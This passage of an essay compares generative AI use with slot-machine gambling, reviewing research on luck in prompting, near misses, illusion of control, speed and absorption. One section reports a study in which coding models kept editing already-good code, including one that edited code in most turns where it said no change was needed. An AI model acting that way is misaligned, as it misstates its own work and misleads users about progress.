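*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how people react to luck. In December 2023, the researchers asked people on Prolific to write prompts that would recreate a target picture as closely as possible. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which the language model GPT-4 rewrote prompts without telling the user. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. They received $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top 20%. The final sample was 1,893 people.

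Participants saw one image per attempt, so they couldn't tell whether a good image came from a good prompt or from luck. The researchers could tell by later rerunning the prompts and comparing each image participants had seen with the average result for its prompt. They classed an image as better than expected if it was more than 0.45 standard deviations above the average, and worse than expected if it was more than 0.45 below.

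After a lucky image, people stayed closer to the prompt that had produced it and were more likely to keep its full wording and add to it. Their next image also tended to be closer to the target. An image that was luckier by one standard deviation made the next prompt only about 0.3 words longer. Luck on the first attempt had no clear effect on how people prompted over the rest of the task.

Jahani and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely people stuck to their last prompt after seeing an unlucky image compared with an ordinary one. They suggest that building on lucky results may give too much weight to chance. It is still a reasonable strategy for someone who sees only one image per attempt, since a good image is some evidence of a good prompt.

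Gamblers chase losses when they keep playing to win back what they have lost. This experiment can't show whether AI users do something similar, because everyone had to make ten attempts and the analysis stopped at the tenth. Participants spent time but no money on an extra attempt. The researchers also excluded anyone who submitted the same prompt five or more times in a row, although that is the behaviour most like playing a slot machine.

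Some participants made more than ten attempts. Before most of the exclusions, 2,029 people had submitted 24,123 prompts, or about 12 each. Jahani and colleagues left out the extra attempts because people who kept going may have differed from those who stopped, but those attempts are the most interesting ones for research on compulsive use. Researchers could check whether people whose tenth image was unlucky were more likely to make an eleventh, although the bonus gave everyone a reason to continue.

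A better experiment would let people stop whenever they liked. One group would get good images at random, and another would get the same share in a regular pattern, such as every third attempt. The experiment would test whether people in the first group kept generating for longer after getting an image they were happy with.

### Why success usually ends the search

A gambler can put winnings straight back into the machine, but an illustrator who finally gets the right picture of a lighthouse usually has no reason to generate another. The illustrator's search ends after one reward, while Ferster and Skinner's pigeons could earn food repeatedly. An illustrator who needs 50 pictures goes through 50 searches, which is closer to what the pigeons experienced, but the number of searches still depends on the job.

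Unlike slot machine players, users can also improve their odds. In the same experiment, people with DALL-E 3 produced images modestly closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2 did (by about 0.19 standard deviations). Jahani and colleagues then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 and found that about half of the improvement came from the better model. The other half came from the prompts people wrote once they saw what that model could do.

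A product's design can take away some of this control. When GPT-4 secretly rewrote people's prompts, the benefit of having DALL-E 3 fell by 58%. GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or slightly changed what the user asked for. Someone using such a product might blame bad luck for a problem the rewriting caused.

AI users may also have good reason to keep trying after many failures. Another try is worthwhile if the chance of an acceptable result multiplied by its value is greater than the cost of the try. This is often true of a useful image, even when the chance is low. A gambling machine never meets this condition in money terms, because its return to player is below 100%.

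### Uses with no natural end

All of this works best for people who have a specific task to finish. Someone roleplaying with a chatbot has no final version to accept, and each good reply can prompt another message. One person in the study by Shen and colleagues could not "stop the urge for trying out new ideas for story prompts", and others had several conversations going with versions of the same character. Making images and coding can also be open-ended when people do them for fun. A good picture may suggest a variation, and a hobby programmer who gets one feature working can immediately ask for another.

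This is a strong objection to the idea that success stops people from using AI too much, but weaker support for the slot machine comparison, because a variable-ratio schedule requires some attempts to go unrewarded. If almost every reply is good enough to continue the story, there is little uncertainty about getting a reward. The comparison could still hold if users are waiting for something better than an acceptable reply. Someone who finds nine in ten replies pleasant and one in ten thrilling may be on a variable-ratio schedule for the thrilling ones.

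Chatbot users who describe themselves as addicted do not seem to think of it this way. Shen and colleagues recorded which features of chatbots people blamed for their use, and the appendix to their paper lists nine:

- agreeableness
- availability
- customisation
- emotional manipulation through human-like behaviour
- instant feedback
- limitless nature
- multiple chats
- personalisation
- uninterrupted play

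Among entries the researchers could assign to one of their three types of addiction, customisation came up most often (32 entries), followed by the limitless nature of chatbots (27) and agreeableness (18). The list does not include unpredictability.

This absence is informative because the researchers used the four patterns from 2025 to guide their coding of the posts, so they are unlikely to have missed complaints about unpredictable replies. In their discussion, they say the posts support the patterns of agreeable responses and immediate presentation, but they don't mention non-deterministic responses. Their "AI Genie" explanation is also more about control than chance.

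However, a reinforcement schedule can affect people who have never noticed it. One poster did say that AI had damaged their attention span because of the unmatched variety of new responses. Variety is not quite the same as unpredictability, but a chatbot that always gave the same reply would have neither. The posts are good evidence that most of these chatbot users do not think unpredictability hooked them. They provide little evidence about image generators, where a higher share of attempts may fail.

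### What happens as hit rates rise

AI products are getting much better at some tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

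If every project had the same chance of success on each attempt, the average number of attempts would have fallen from 40 to about 2.4, and the uncertainty of each attempt would have risen from 0.02 to 0.24, which is close to the maximum. If uncertainty makes people keep trying, agents may have become more compelling to use for this kind of work as they improved. Few people would persist through 40 failures anyway, and Ferster and Skinner's pigeons also gave up when rewards became too rare.

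But the score is an average over many projects. An agent that always succeeded at 41.3% of them and always failed at the rest would get the same score, and trying again would be pointless. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, so the number of attempts a user needs could be very different from 2.4.

Users may also respond to better products by attempting harder tasks. Someone who always chooses tasks at which the product succeeds three times in ten will keep needing 3.3 tries on average, however good the product gets. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether people do this. In the image experiment, people with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people with DALL-E 2 did, and the gap grew over successive attempts. They were asking for more detail, but the researchers had given them a picture to copy, so they could not choose a harder task.

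Jahani and colleagues also describe a mathematical model of how much effort is worth putting into prompts. The quality of the result is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the capacity of the AI model, s is the user's skill and x is the user's effort. If each unit of effort costs k, the best amount of effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs). Under this formula, a better AI model calls for more effort while θs is less than about 2.7 times k and less effort after that, although they write that the best amount increases as the AI model improves.

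For example, if s is 1 and k is 0.1, the best amount of effort rises from 2.7 to 3.7 as θ increases from 0.15 to 0.27, then falls to 2.3 when θ reaches 1. It peaks in between because a product that barely works does not justify much effort and one that works very well does not need much. By this reasoning, people should put the most effort into products that are promising but unreliable, even if unpredictability has no special appeal to them. The formula assumes that the task stays the same, so it leaves out users who respond to a better product by trying something more ambitious.

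## Almost-right results and the feeling of control

AI products often produce results that are almost right, such as a poster with one misspelt word or a program that runs but gets one calculation wrong. Gambling machines also produce losing results that look close to wins, and psychologists have studied for decades whether such results keep people playing. A related worry is that people who seem to be getting closer to the result they want will feel in control of results that depend heavily on chance.

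### Near misses and losses disguised as wins

A typical near miss on a three-reel machine shows two jackpot symbols on the line that pays and a third just above or below it. Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* that such results are often deliberate. Designers can weight the virtual reels so that the positions next to a jackpot symbol come up especially often. Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to play again, at no cost to the machine's owner.

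Losses disguised as wins occur on machines that take bets on many lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines, or 20 cents in all, and gets 15 cents back. The machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a real win, but the player has lost 5 cents. After 100 such spins, the player would have lost $5 of the $20 staked, although each spin looked and sounded much like a win.

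According to *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, people tend to bet on as many lines as they can, and then get more disguised losses than real wins. If 100 spins included 10 real wins and 15 disguised losses, a player who counted both as wins would remember 25 wins.

### What these results do to gamblers

Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 studies published between 1991 and 2015. Forty were about near misses, ten were about losses disguised as wins and one was about both. Most used simulated machines. The studies differed too much to combine statistically, so the reviewers counted how many supported each conclusion.

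| Outcome | Findings |
|---|---|
| Skin conductance (a sign of arousal) after near misses | Rose in 10 of 11 studies |
| Wish to keep playing after near misses | Stronger in nine studies |
| Heart rate after near misses | Faster in two studies, slower in two, unchanged in two |
| Size of the next bet after near misses | Larger in one study, smaller in one, unchanged in one |
| Amount of play with near misses | Longer sessions in three studies, no change in the number of plays in three others |
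| Players' estimates of how often they won, with disguised losses | Too high in five studies |

Studies fairly consistently find that disguised losses make people overestimate their wins, and sound seems to be part of the reason. In a later experiment, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (*Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, 2020) replaced the celebratory sounds with negative ones. Players then responded to disguised losses more as they did to ordinary losses, judging by how long they paused before the next spin.

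It is much less clear that near misses make people play for longer. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, criticise two of the three studies that Barton and colleagues cite as evidence of longer sessions. In one, by Côté and colleagues, people first played 48 rounds with 12 near misses and 9 wins. A near miss came just before every win, so the chance of winning was 75% in the round after a near miss, compared with 19% in a round picked at random. Players therefore had good reason to keep going after a near miss, which they would not have on a real slot machine.

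In the other study, Kassinove and Schare gave people near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of plays and then stopped all wins and near misses. After that, the 30% group played longest, averaging about 10 plays, compared with 6 or 7 in the other groups. The numbers varied so widely within each group that a few persistent players could have produced the difference. Another team tried to replicate this finding and a similar one, but the share of near misses affected persistence in only one of its three experiments.

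Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests with pigeons and students. The students paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents one time in five. After 300 plays the wins stopped, and the researchers replaced them with near misses for some students and with losses that looked less like wins for others. Among the 178 who got that far, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept playing. The pigeons showed no clear difference either.

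These experiments are not decisive. The students' game returned 8 cents on average for every 5 cents staked until the wins stopped, so it paid far better than a slot machine. In a further experiment, even a signal that pigeons had clearly learned to associate with food did not keep them pecking once the food stopped, so the test may be bad at detecting this kind of effect.

More recent replications support a short-term effect. Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024), in *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, ran a series of experiments with about 150 to 170 people each and registered their hypotheses in advance. After a near miss, people felt more motivated to continue, started the next spin sooner and bet more than after an ordinary loss. Participants also found near misses more pleasant than other losses, which the researchers had not expected. But Stange and Dixon (2020), in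 *Scratch card near-miss outcomes increase the urge to gamble*, found that near misses on scratch cards increased the urge to continue without changing what people did next.

Near misses probably make people want to play again, but the evidence that they lengthen gambling sessions is weak. A designer who groans "so close" at a nearly perfect image may feel the same urge, but that reaction alone doesn't mean the designer will generate more images than the job requires.

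### The illusion of control

The psychologist Ellen Langer described the illusion of control in 1975. Newall and colleagues explain it as gamblers misjudging how much choice, mastery or skill improves their chances of winning. A player on an ordinary slot machine chooses when to press the button and how many lines to bet on, and may feel that these decisions help.

Prompting is different because the wording does affect the output. A closer parallel is the skill-based gaming machine, where the player's performance has some effect on the result. The size of that effect varies widely between machines. British fruit machines have "nudge" and "hold" buttons because the government would not license machines for pubs if they depended purely on chance, but even players who use the buttons skilfully cannot come out ahead in the long run. At the other extreme, a poker machine introduced in 2009 had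 a computer opponent that played very well but not perfectly, so an expert could in principle have made a long-run profit.

Some gambling machines mix chance and skill in a single round. In one based on the television show *Deal or No Deal*, players choose a briefcase, which is pure chance, and then compete to grab playing cards, which takes some judgement and coordination. Newall and colleagues think such machines make it hard for gamblers to tell whether their skill is improving their returns.

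AI users have a similar problem. Someone who changes "a dog" to "a wet terrier on a beach at dusk" does influence what the picture shows. But as in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, a user who sees one picture per prompt can't tell how much of an improvement comes from the new wording and how much from luck.

Newall and colleagues point out that sports bettors with a stronger illusion of control are more likely to build their own complicated bets, which usually lose. It would be useful to know whether people who overrate their prompting skill write more elaborate prompts or make more attempts. Skill might also protect some people. In the same review, they suggest that skill-based features could make gambling machines less harmful if they interrupt the trance-like state that ordinary machines can produce.

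### Faulty code as a disguised loss

*Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026), an essay on the website of the AI company fast.ai, applies these ideas to programming. Vibe coding means having AI write large amounts of complex code, often without intending that anyone will read it. Thomas compares the result to a loss disguised as a win, because the code looks like an achievement but may contain hidden bugs or be too complicated to change later.

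Thomas's main example is the software developer Armin Ronacher, who described two months of excessive prompting and little sleep. He built many tools and felt great about quite a few of them, but then didn't use them or found they didn't work as expected. Thomas thinks the quantity of code, and the signs of an agent working hard, can have the same effect as a slot machine's celebratory noises. She also argues that vibe coding gives people a false sense of control. They choose among options the model offers, which can lead them towards designs they would not have chosen themselves. She links this to dark flow, a state of deep absorption that researchers have described in gamblers.

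The comparison fits some code. Suppose a programmer could write a feature by hand in 60 minutes. With AI, the programmer gets a version that appears to work in 10 minutes, then later spends 65 minutes fixing it. The programmer has lost 15 minutes but may well remember the first 10 as a success.

In one respect, this loss is harder to see than the gambler's. A slot machine player can see after every spin that the balance has fallen by 5 cents. But as Thomas says, people who vibe code may not know for hours, weeks or months whether their code is any good.

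But a payout of 15 cents on a 20-cent bet is always a loss, whereas faulty code may still be worth having. If the repairs in the example had taken 20 minutes instead of 65, the programmer would have saved half an hour. Ronacher's story shows that some of this work disappoints people, but one person's experience can't show how often the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

### Felt and measured benefits

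Thomas supports her argument with a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers did 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

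For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers in effect took 119 minutes with it and thought they had taken 80. On average, AI slowed them down while they believed it was saving them time, much as a disguised loss costs a gambler money. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Fortune that most of the developers had to spend a lot of time cleaning up generally useful code to fit their projects.

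Even in early 2025, this result did not apply to all programming. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI features made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster on a complex task, although with a wide margin of error. METR's developers knew their projects unusually well, and they weren't necessarily vibe coding. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates of their own speed a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

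The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but the real speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. Some participants also worked on other things while an agent was running, which made their time hard to measure.

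Models have improved a lot since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people tried to make AI training code run faster. Those randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, but it suggests that newer models bring real gains.

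People may still overestimate their gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One likely reason for the gap is that people take on tasks that aren't very important because AI makes them quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for a project that doesn't need one. Ronacher's unused tools fit this explanation well.

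Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. The sample is tiny, and the survey had no objective measure of most people's productivity. But someone who feels three times as productive and is really 1.5 times as productive has still gained, so this is not a disguised loss, which has to leave the person worse off.

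The person who feels the benefit of an AI tool may also not be the one who fixes its mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents increased coding productivity, but software output did not rise by as much. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A programmer could honestly count an agent's work as a success without noticing the extra hours a colleague spent reviewing it.

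### Coding agents that keep editing

An agent can also give a false impression of progress by changing code that is already good enough. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested five models on 60 small codebases, including standard algorithms and student projects that had earned high grades. Another AI system played a novice developer who asked for more refactoring (tidying the code without changing what it does) ten times in a row, without ever saying what to change or why.

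The models left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns. Most of the improvement in measured code quality came in the first turn, but the models also edited the code in at least 2,246 of the 2,700 later turns. Those later edits mostly added code and made its parts more dependent on one another, without noticeably improving it.

On the algorithms, GPT-5.4 never stopped editing, and over ten turns it changed about 31 times as many lines as the original programs contained. It also removed elements it had added earlier, an average of 13 per program. Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped after about three turns on average but often started again when asked. On the student projects, it edited the code in 72% of the turns in which it said no change was needed.

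After every request, an AI coding tool may return new code, explanations and a long list of changes. A novice could easily mistake these for progress and ask again. Slot machines also accept bets for as long as the player has money, but a losing spin doesn't produce anything that looks like finished work.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately made their test difficult, almost adversarial, to see whether an agent would resist a user who never stopped asking. The results therefore don't show how often real developers get into this situation, or that unnecessary edits make people use agents more. The models sometimes resisted, explicitly declining to make changes in 378 of the 454 turns without an edit and asking for a concrete goal in 275.

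### How much of prompting is luck

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) measured how well people could steer image models towards a particular result in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*. They generated a target picture with one of ten models, showed it to a participant and gave that person five attempts to recreate it by prompting the same model. The model had already made the target, so a failure couldn't mean that it was unable to produce the picture. The study covered 554 target images and 277 participants.

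Other participants rated 60% of people's attempts to match the target as unsatisfactory. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Participants' best images had similarity scores about 23% higher than their first ones. This improvement may not reflect learning, because the best of several attempts will usually beat the first even if nobody learns anything. If each score were drawn at random from the same normal distribution, the best of five would average about 1.16 standard deviations above the first.

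To estimate how much of the improvement came from trying several prompts, the researchers took 100 of the sessions and gave each participant's first prompt to the language model GPT-4o. It wrote new, more detailed versions without seeing the target or any of the generated images. The researchers then measured how much GPT-4o's best image and the participant's best image each improved on the first image. GPT-4o achieved 52% of the participants' average improvement with four rewrites, the same number the participants had, and 87% with 20.

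So about half of people's apparent improvement at prompting could have come from varying the prompt blindly and keeping the best picture. This doesn't mean that prompting is half luck, because GPT-4o started from a description written by someone who had seen the target, and the comparison leaves out the skill that went into that first prompt. Adding detail may also be a good general strategy, in which case some of the 52% reflects GPT-4o's skill at writing prompts. Also rerunning the first prompt unchanged could have separated these effects better.

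People also did better with four informed rewrites than GPT-4o did with 20 blind ones. They evidently used what they could see, either by comparing their images with the target or by describing details they had left out at first. Their feeling of control was therefore partly justified, unlike a slot machine player's.

The researchers did not ask participants why they thought their images had improved, so the study can't show that they had an illusion of control, but it does show how one could arise. A person who rewrites a prompt four times and gets one much better picture will naturally credit the rewriting, even though half of the average improvement did not require looking at the results.

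Results were worse in a similar test with five language models. Participants tried to get a model to reproduce a target headline without using the headline's words. Their last attempt was closer to the target than their first 47% of the time, so they showed no sign of improvement.

### Repairing an almost-right result

A near miss on a slot machine doesn't help the player predict the next spin. Pisklak and colleagues contrast this with a beginner practising free throws in basketball. If the ball hits the rim, the throw was nearly right, so it makes sense to repeat it with a small correction. *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines* describes the response to near misses as something people learn in everyday life, where it is useful, and then misapply to gambling.

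AI users are often more like the basketball player. An illustrator can keep a good picture and edit out the misspelt word, and a programmer can use an error message to find the faulty line. A gambler who gets two jackpot symbols can't keep them and spin only the third reel.

Vafa and colleagues showed how much it helps to keep partial successes. In another experiment, with 500 people, some participants could not rewrite their prompt after the first image. Instead, they chose one of two variations in each round or kept the image they had. When a system trained to make useful suggestions selected the variations, the last image was closer to the target than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for people who rewrote prompts.

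However, an almost-right result is not always worth repairing, and drafts that look equally close to finished may differ in how likely a repair is to work. Suppose a fresh attempt takes 2 minutes to generate and check, and has a 20% chance of being acceptable. Starting again until one succeeds takes 10 minutes on average. If a repair takes 5 minutes and works 70% of the time, repairing takes about 7 minutes on average. If it works only 30% of the time, repairing takes nearly 17 minutes.

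This calculation assumes that a failed repair does no damage, which is optimistic for both images and code, because asking for one small correction can change parts that were already right. Three or four failed repairs, like a run of bad images from the same prompt, are a reason to try a different approach, in this case starting over.

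## Speed, absorption and missing stopping points

A gambler on a modern machine can place hundreds of bets an hour, and the game never ends. Many AI products also respond within seconds and will continue for as long as the user does. Gambling researchers have tested whether speed makes people play more and studied the absorbed state that many machine players describe.

### Plays per hour and money lost

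The expected loss per hour on a gambling machine is stake × plays per hour × (1 − return to player). At $1 a play, 600 plays an hour and a return of 92%, this comes to $1 × 600 × 0.08, or $48. Halving the speed to 300 plays an hour halves the expected loss to $24.

Six hundred plays an hour is one every six seconds, and many machines are faster. Natasha Dow Schüll (2012), in *Addiction by Design*, a study of machine gambling in Las Vegas, writes that players can complete a game every three to four seconds. At that speed, with the same stake and return, they would lose an average of $72 to $96 an hour. Players also set their own pace. Harris and Griffiths (2017), in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, describe an experiment in a British arcade in which regular gamblers played eight times a minute and less regular gamblers played six times.

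The formula gives the loss per hour, not per session. Someone who plays at half the speed can expect to lose just as much if they play for twice as long or double their stake. Whether slower games save people money therefore depends on how players respond.

### Experiments on speed

Harris and Griffiths reviewed 11 studies of the speed of gambling games, nine of which were experiments. In most of them, gamblers preferred faster games and found them more exciting, and several studies found that fast games appealed especially to people with gambling problems. Effects on behaviour were less consistent.

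| Players | Seconds per game | Behaviour in faster games |
|---|---|---|
| 779 gamblers in Australian venues | 3.5 or 5 | No significant change in time, number of bets or money lost |
| 24 gamblers in South Australia | 3.5 or 5 | More games, no significant change in spending |
| 43 occasional gamblers in Quebec | 5 or 15 | More games, no significant change in time or money spent |
| 10 people in treatment for gambling problems in Spain | 2 or 10 | 56 games instead of 39 |
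| 62 students in Norway | 0.4, 1.7 or 3 | No overall change in bet size, but at-risk players bet more than others at the fastest speed |

Harris and Griffiths see an overall trend towards more bets, longer play and more difficulty stopping. The evidence for more bets is reasonable, although a fast machine also fits more games into the same time. The evidence for longer play is weak. In the Spanish experiment, the patients probably spent longer on the slow games, even though they played fewer of them. 39 games at ten seconds each would take six and a half minutes, while 56 games at two seconds each would take just under two.

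One Danish experiment suggests that speed makes it harder for people with gambling problems to stop. Nine out of 15 pathological gamblers kept playing a two-second machine until the researchers told them to stop, compared with six on a three-second machine. Among 15 other gamblers, one did so on the faster machine and three on the slower one. The groups were very small, and the researchers could not make the two machines pay out equally.

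A later experiment was much larger and slowed the game far more. In *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,002 British adults who had played online roulette. They gave each person £4 to gamble with and capped bets at £2. Some people played a commercial game at its normal speed, while others could spin only once every 60 seconds. The average time between spins was 21 seconds in the normal game and 89 seconds in the slow one, according to CQUniversity, where Newall worked.

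People with the slow game gambled less money because they made fewer spins, which outweighed any increase in bet size. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) adds that these people spent more time playing. They would have had to play for more than four times as long to make as many spins as the others.

A slower game can thus save gamblers money while taking up more of their time. This matters for AI because someone who pays a flat monthly subscription for a chatbot mainly stands to lose time.

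The experiment probably overstates what a slower game would achieve elsewhere. People gambling at home can switch to a faster game, but participants could not, and the £2 cap limited how far they could raise their bets. Harris and Griffiths warn that gamblers may respond to slower machines by betting more, playing several at once or moving online.

### The machine zone

The anthropologist Schüll did fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas. Many of the gamblers she interviewed described a trance-like state they called the zone. Mollie, a hotel worker who sometimes spent entire paychecks over two days, said she played "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters", not to win.

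Some players even disliked winning. In *Gambled Away*, an article drawn from her book, Schüll quotes Lola, a waitress, who said a win could disappoint her, especially if it came right away. Patsy, a welfare officer, was annoyed when she got a royal flush because she had to wait for staff to pay her. Another player, Sharon, called the machine "one of the few places I'm certain about anything". She knew that each bet would win or lose at once and that she could then make another.

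The gamblers in these accounts valued wins because they paid for more play, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people keep playing mainly in the hope of an unpredictable win. Sharon's wish for certainty is closer to what chatbot users on Reddit said about getting exactly what they wanted than to the unpredictable rewards behind the usual slot machine comparison.

The industry knew about the zone. At a trade show panel Schüll attended, industry representatives discussed gamblers' desire for "time-on-device" and new technology that helped satisfy it. A game developer said people could "really get into that zone" on the newer products. The panellists presented long sessions as something customers wanted. Mollie would have agreed, although she also said she had become less able to stop.

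Schüll met some of her interviewees through Gamblers Anonymous, a self-help group, so their experiences may be unusual even among regular players. Interviews also cannot separate the effect of a machine from the troubles that led someone to play it. Several of these gamblers, for example, had demanding jobs dealing with the public and said they wanted to get away from people.

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader's review of Schüll's book, points out that absorption in chess or surgery ends when the game or operation does. Machine gambling has no such end, so players often stop only when their money runs out. A gambler named Sharon spent four days in a casino trying to lose everything, then found three nickels in her bedroom and drove back to gamble them too.

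### Dark flow

Psychologists have since tried to measure the zone. Complete and often enjoyable absorption in an activity is usually called *flow*. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* shortens "the dark side of flow" to "dark flow" for the gambling version. In its questionnaire, players rate how far they agree with statements such as "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me".

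Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, tested 110 regular slot machine players at a Canadian casino. Each person played 300 spins on a simulated 20-line machine and 300 on a simulated single-line machine, and every spin cost 20 cents. On the 20-line game, 40 spins were wins and 63 were losses disguised as wins, so about a third of spins produced celebratory sounds and animations, compared with only 16 spins on the single-line game.

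After every 50 spins, the researchers asked players what they were thinking about. Players were more often thinking about the game when they had 20 lines, and they reported more dark flow and fewer negative feelings. Kruger and colleagues suggest that frequent feedback stops people's minds from wandering to unhappy thoughts. This would help explain why dark flow and depression often go together in their team's studies.

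People who reported more dark flow also tended to have worse gambling problems, even after the researchers accounted for depression, boredom and mindfulness. Dark flow may contribute to gambling problems, or people with gambling problems may become absorbed more easily. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations from a single session.

More stimulation does not always mean more absorption. In *Effects of Audiovisual Cues on Game Immersion during Simulated Slot Machine Gambling* (Arshad, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025), 156 students played a simulated slot machine with three levels of sound and light. They reported the most immersion at the intermediate level, although the researchers had expected it at the highest.

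Speed may not directly cause a trance either. In *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition* (Harris, Gous and colleagues, 2020), 50 regular gamblers without gambling problems played at different speeds. Sometimes the spin button turned red, and players had to avoid pressing it. They managed this 87% of the time when each game took 4.5 seconds, 76% at 3 seconds and 66% at 1.5 seconds. They rated their self-control about the same at every speed, so they apparently didn't notice the difference.

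But at the fastest speed, players reported the least dissociation, a trance-like detachment from their surroundings. This may be because a trance takes time to develop. Every session had 90 games, so the fastest lasted a little over two minutes and the slowest nearly seven. Holding back one button press is much easier to measure than ending a session, but the two may not depend on the same kind of control.

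### Whether gambling becomes a habit

In *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, van Timmeren and Clark (2026) use "habit" in the strict sense of an action that a cue triggers whether or not the person still wants the result. The standard test is to make the result less valuable and see whether the person carries on anyway. Van Timmeren and Clark found no study that had used this test on people with gambling disorder.

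They did find six studies that used a different decision-making task. In three of them, people with gambling problems planned ahead less than others but showed little sign of relying more on habit. Two studies also found that people planned ahead more in a real or virtual casino than in a café.

A study of 60 students who had never used slot machines provides better evidence that playing can become automatic. The students played 200 spins on each of three visits, and with practice they played faster and changed their bets less often. The researchers did not test whether the students would have kept playing if they no longer wanted the money.

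Habits seem to form more easily when results are predictable, so unpredictable wins may slow their development. Van Timmeren and Clark suggest that other rewards of gambling, such as excitement or escape, are fairly predictable because they come with every bet. A chatbot that helps nearly every time could be habit-forming for a similar reason. Some young adults told Milton and colleagues that they turned to a chatbot first for almost any task. They may have formed such a habit, but most did not report trouble controlling it.

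### Speed and stopping points in AI products

Schüll now lists four features that hold people's attention on gambling machines and many apps: solitude, bottomlessness, speed and teasing. Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026) applies her list to social media and other apps that children use. Chatbots have some of the same features, since people mostly use them alone and a conversation can go on indefinitely. Teasing means giving people something close to what they want and holding back the rest. It fits less well with the genie-like quality that UBC describes.

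Although chatbots reply quickly, a conversation is much slower than machine gambling because the user has to read and write. If reading a reply takes 40 seconds and writing the next message takes 20, the user gets through 60 exchanges an hour. A gambling machine that takes 3.5 seconds per game allows more than 1,000 plays in the same time. Image generators can come closer to that pace because people judge pictures quickly. At 15 seconds per set of images, a user could go through 240 sets an hour.

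Harris and Griffiths reviewed British interviews in which a few gamblers said they sometimes played several machines at once because one was too slow. AI users can likewise run several chats or coding agents at once. If an agent takes 20 minutes per task, ten agents together return a result every two minutes on average. Running several also makes it less likely that all of them will be idle at the same time. If five agents are each busy half the time, independently of one another, all five are idle only about 3% of the time.

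Many online slot machines have an auto-play feature that spins repeatedly without further clicks. Jonsson, Carlbring and Lindner (2024) made the feature available for a set period on 40 games at a Swedish online casino and concluded that offering it likely increases total gambling activity. A coding agent similarly keeps trying without the user's involvement, so people may start more work than they would do by hand. But extra spins lose the player more money on average, whereas an agent may finish something useful while its user is asleep.

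An agent often finishes at an unpredictable moment, which gives the user a reason to keep checking. Someone who looks every ten minutes will leave a finished agent idle for about five minutes on average. Checking an agent resembles a variable-interval schedule more than the variable-ratio schedule used in most comparisons with slot machines, because checking more often does not make the agent finish sooner. Van Timmeren and Clark note that habits form faster on interval schedules. Checking on agents might therefore become automatic more easily than regenerating images, but this is a guess based on research that did not involve AI.

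Some developers describe losing sleep. Armin Ronacher, for example, has written about two months of excessive prompting. His account is an anecdote, so it cannot show how common such sessions are, or whether he stayed up because of the agents' speed, the lack of a stopping point or excitement about a new tool.

### When faster tools shorten use

A faster tool can reduce the time spent by someone with a job to finish. An illustrator who accepts 30% of generated pictures needs 3.3 attempts on average to get one they can use. That takes 200 seconds at a minute per attempt, but only 33 at ten seconds per attempt. The illustrator therefore spends less time in total with the faster tool, unless they look for at least six times as many pictures. Gamblers have no equivalent task that a faster machine would help them finish sooner.

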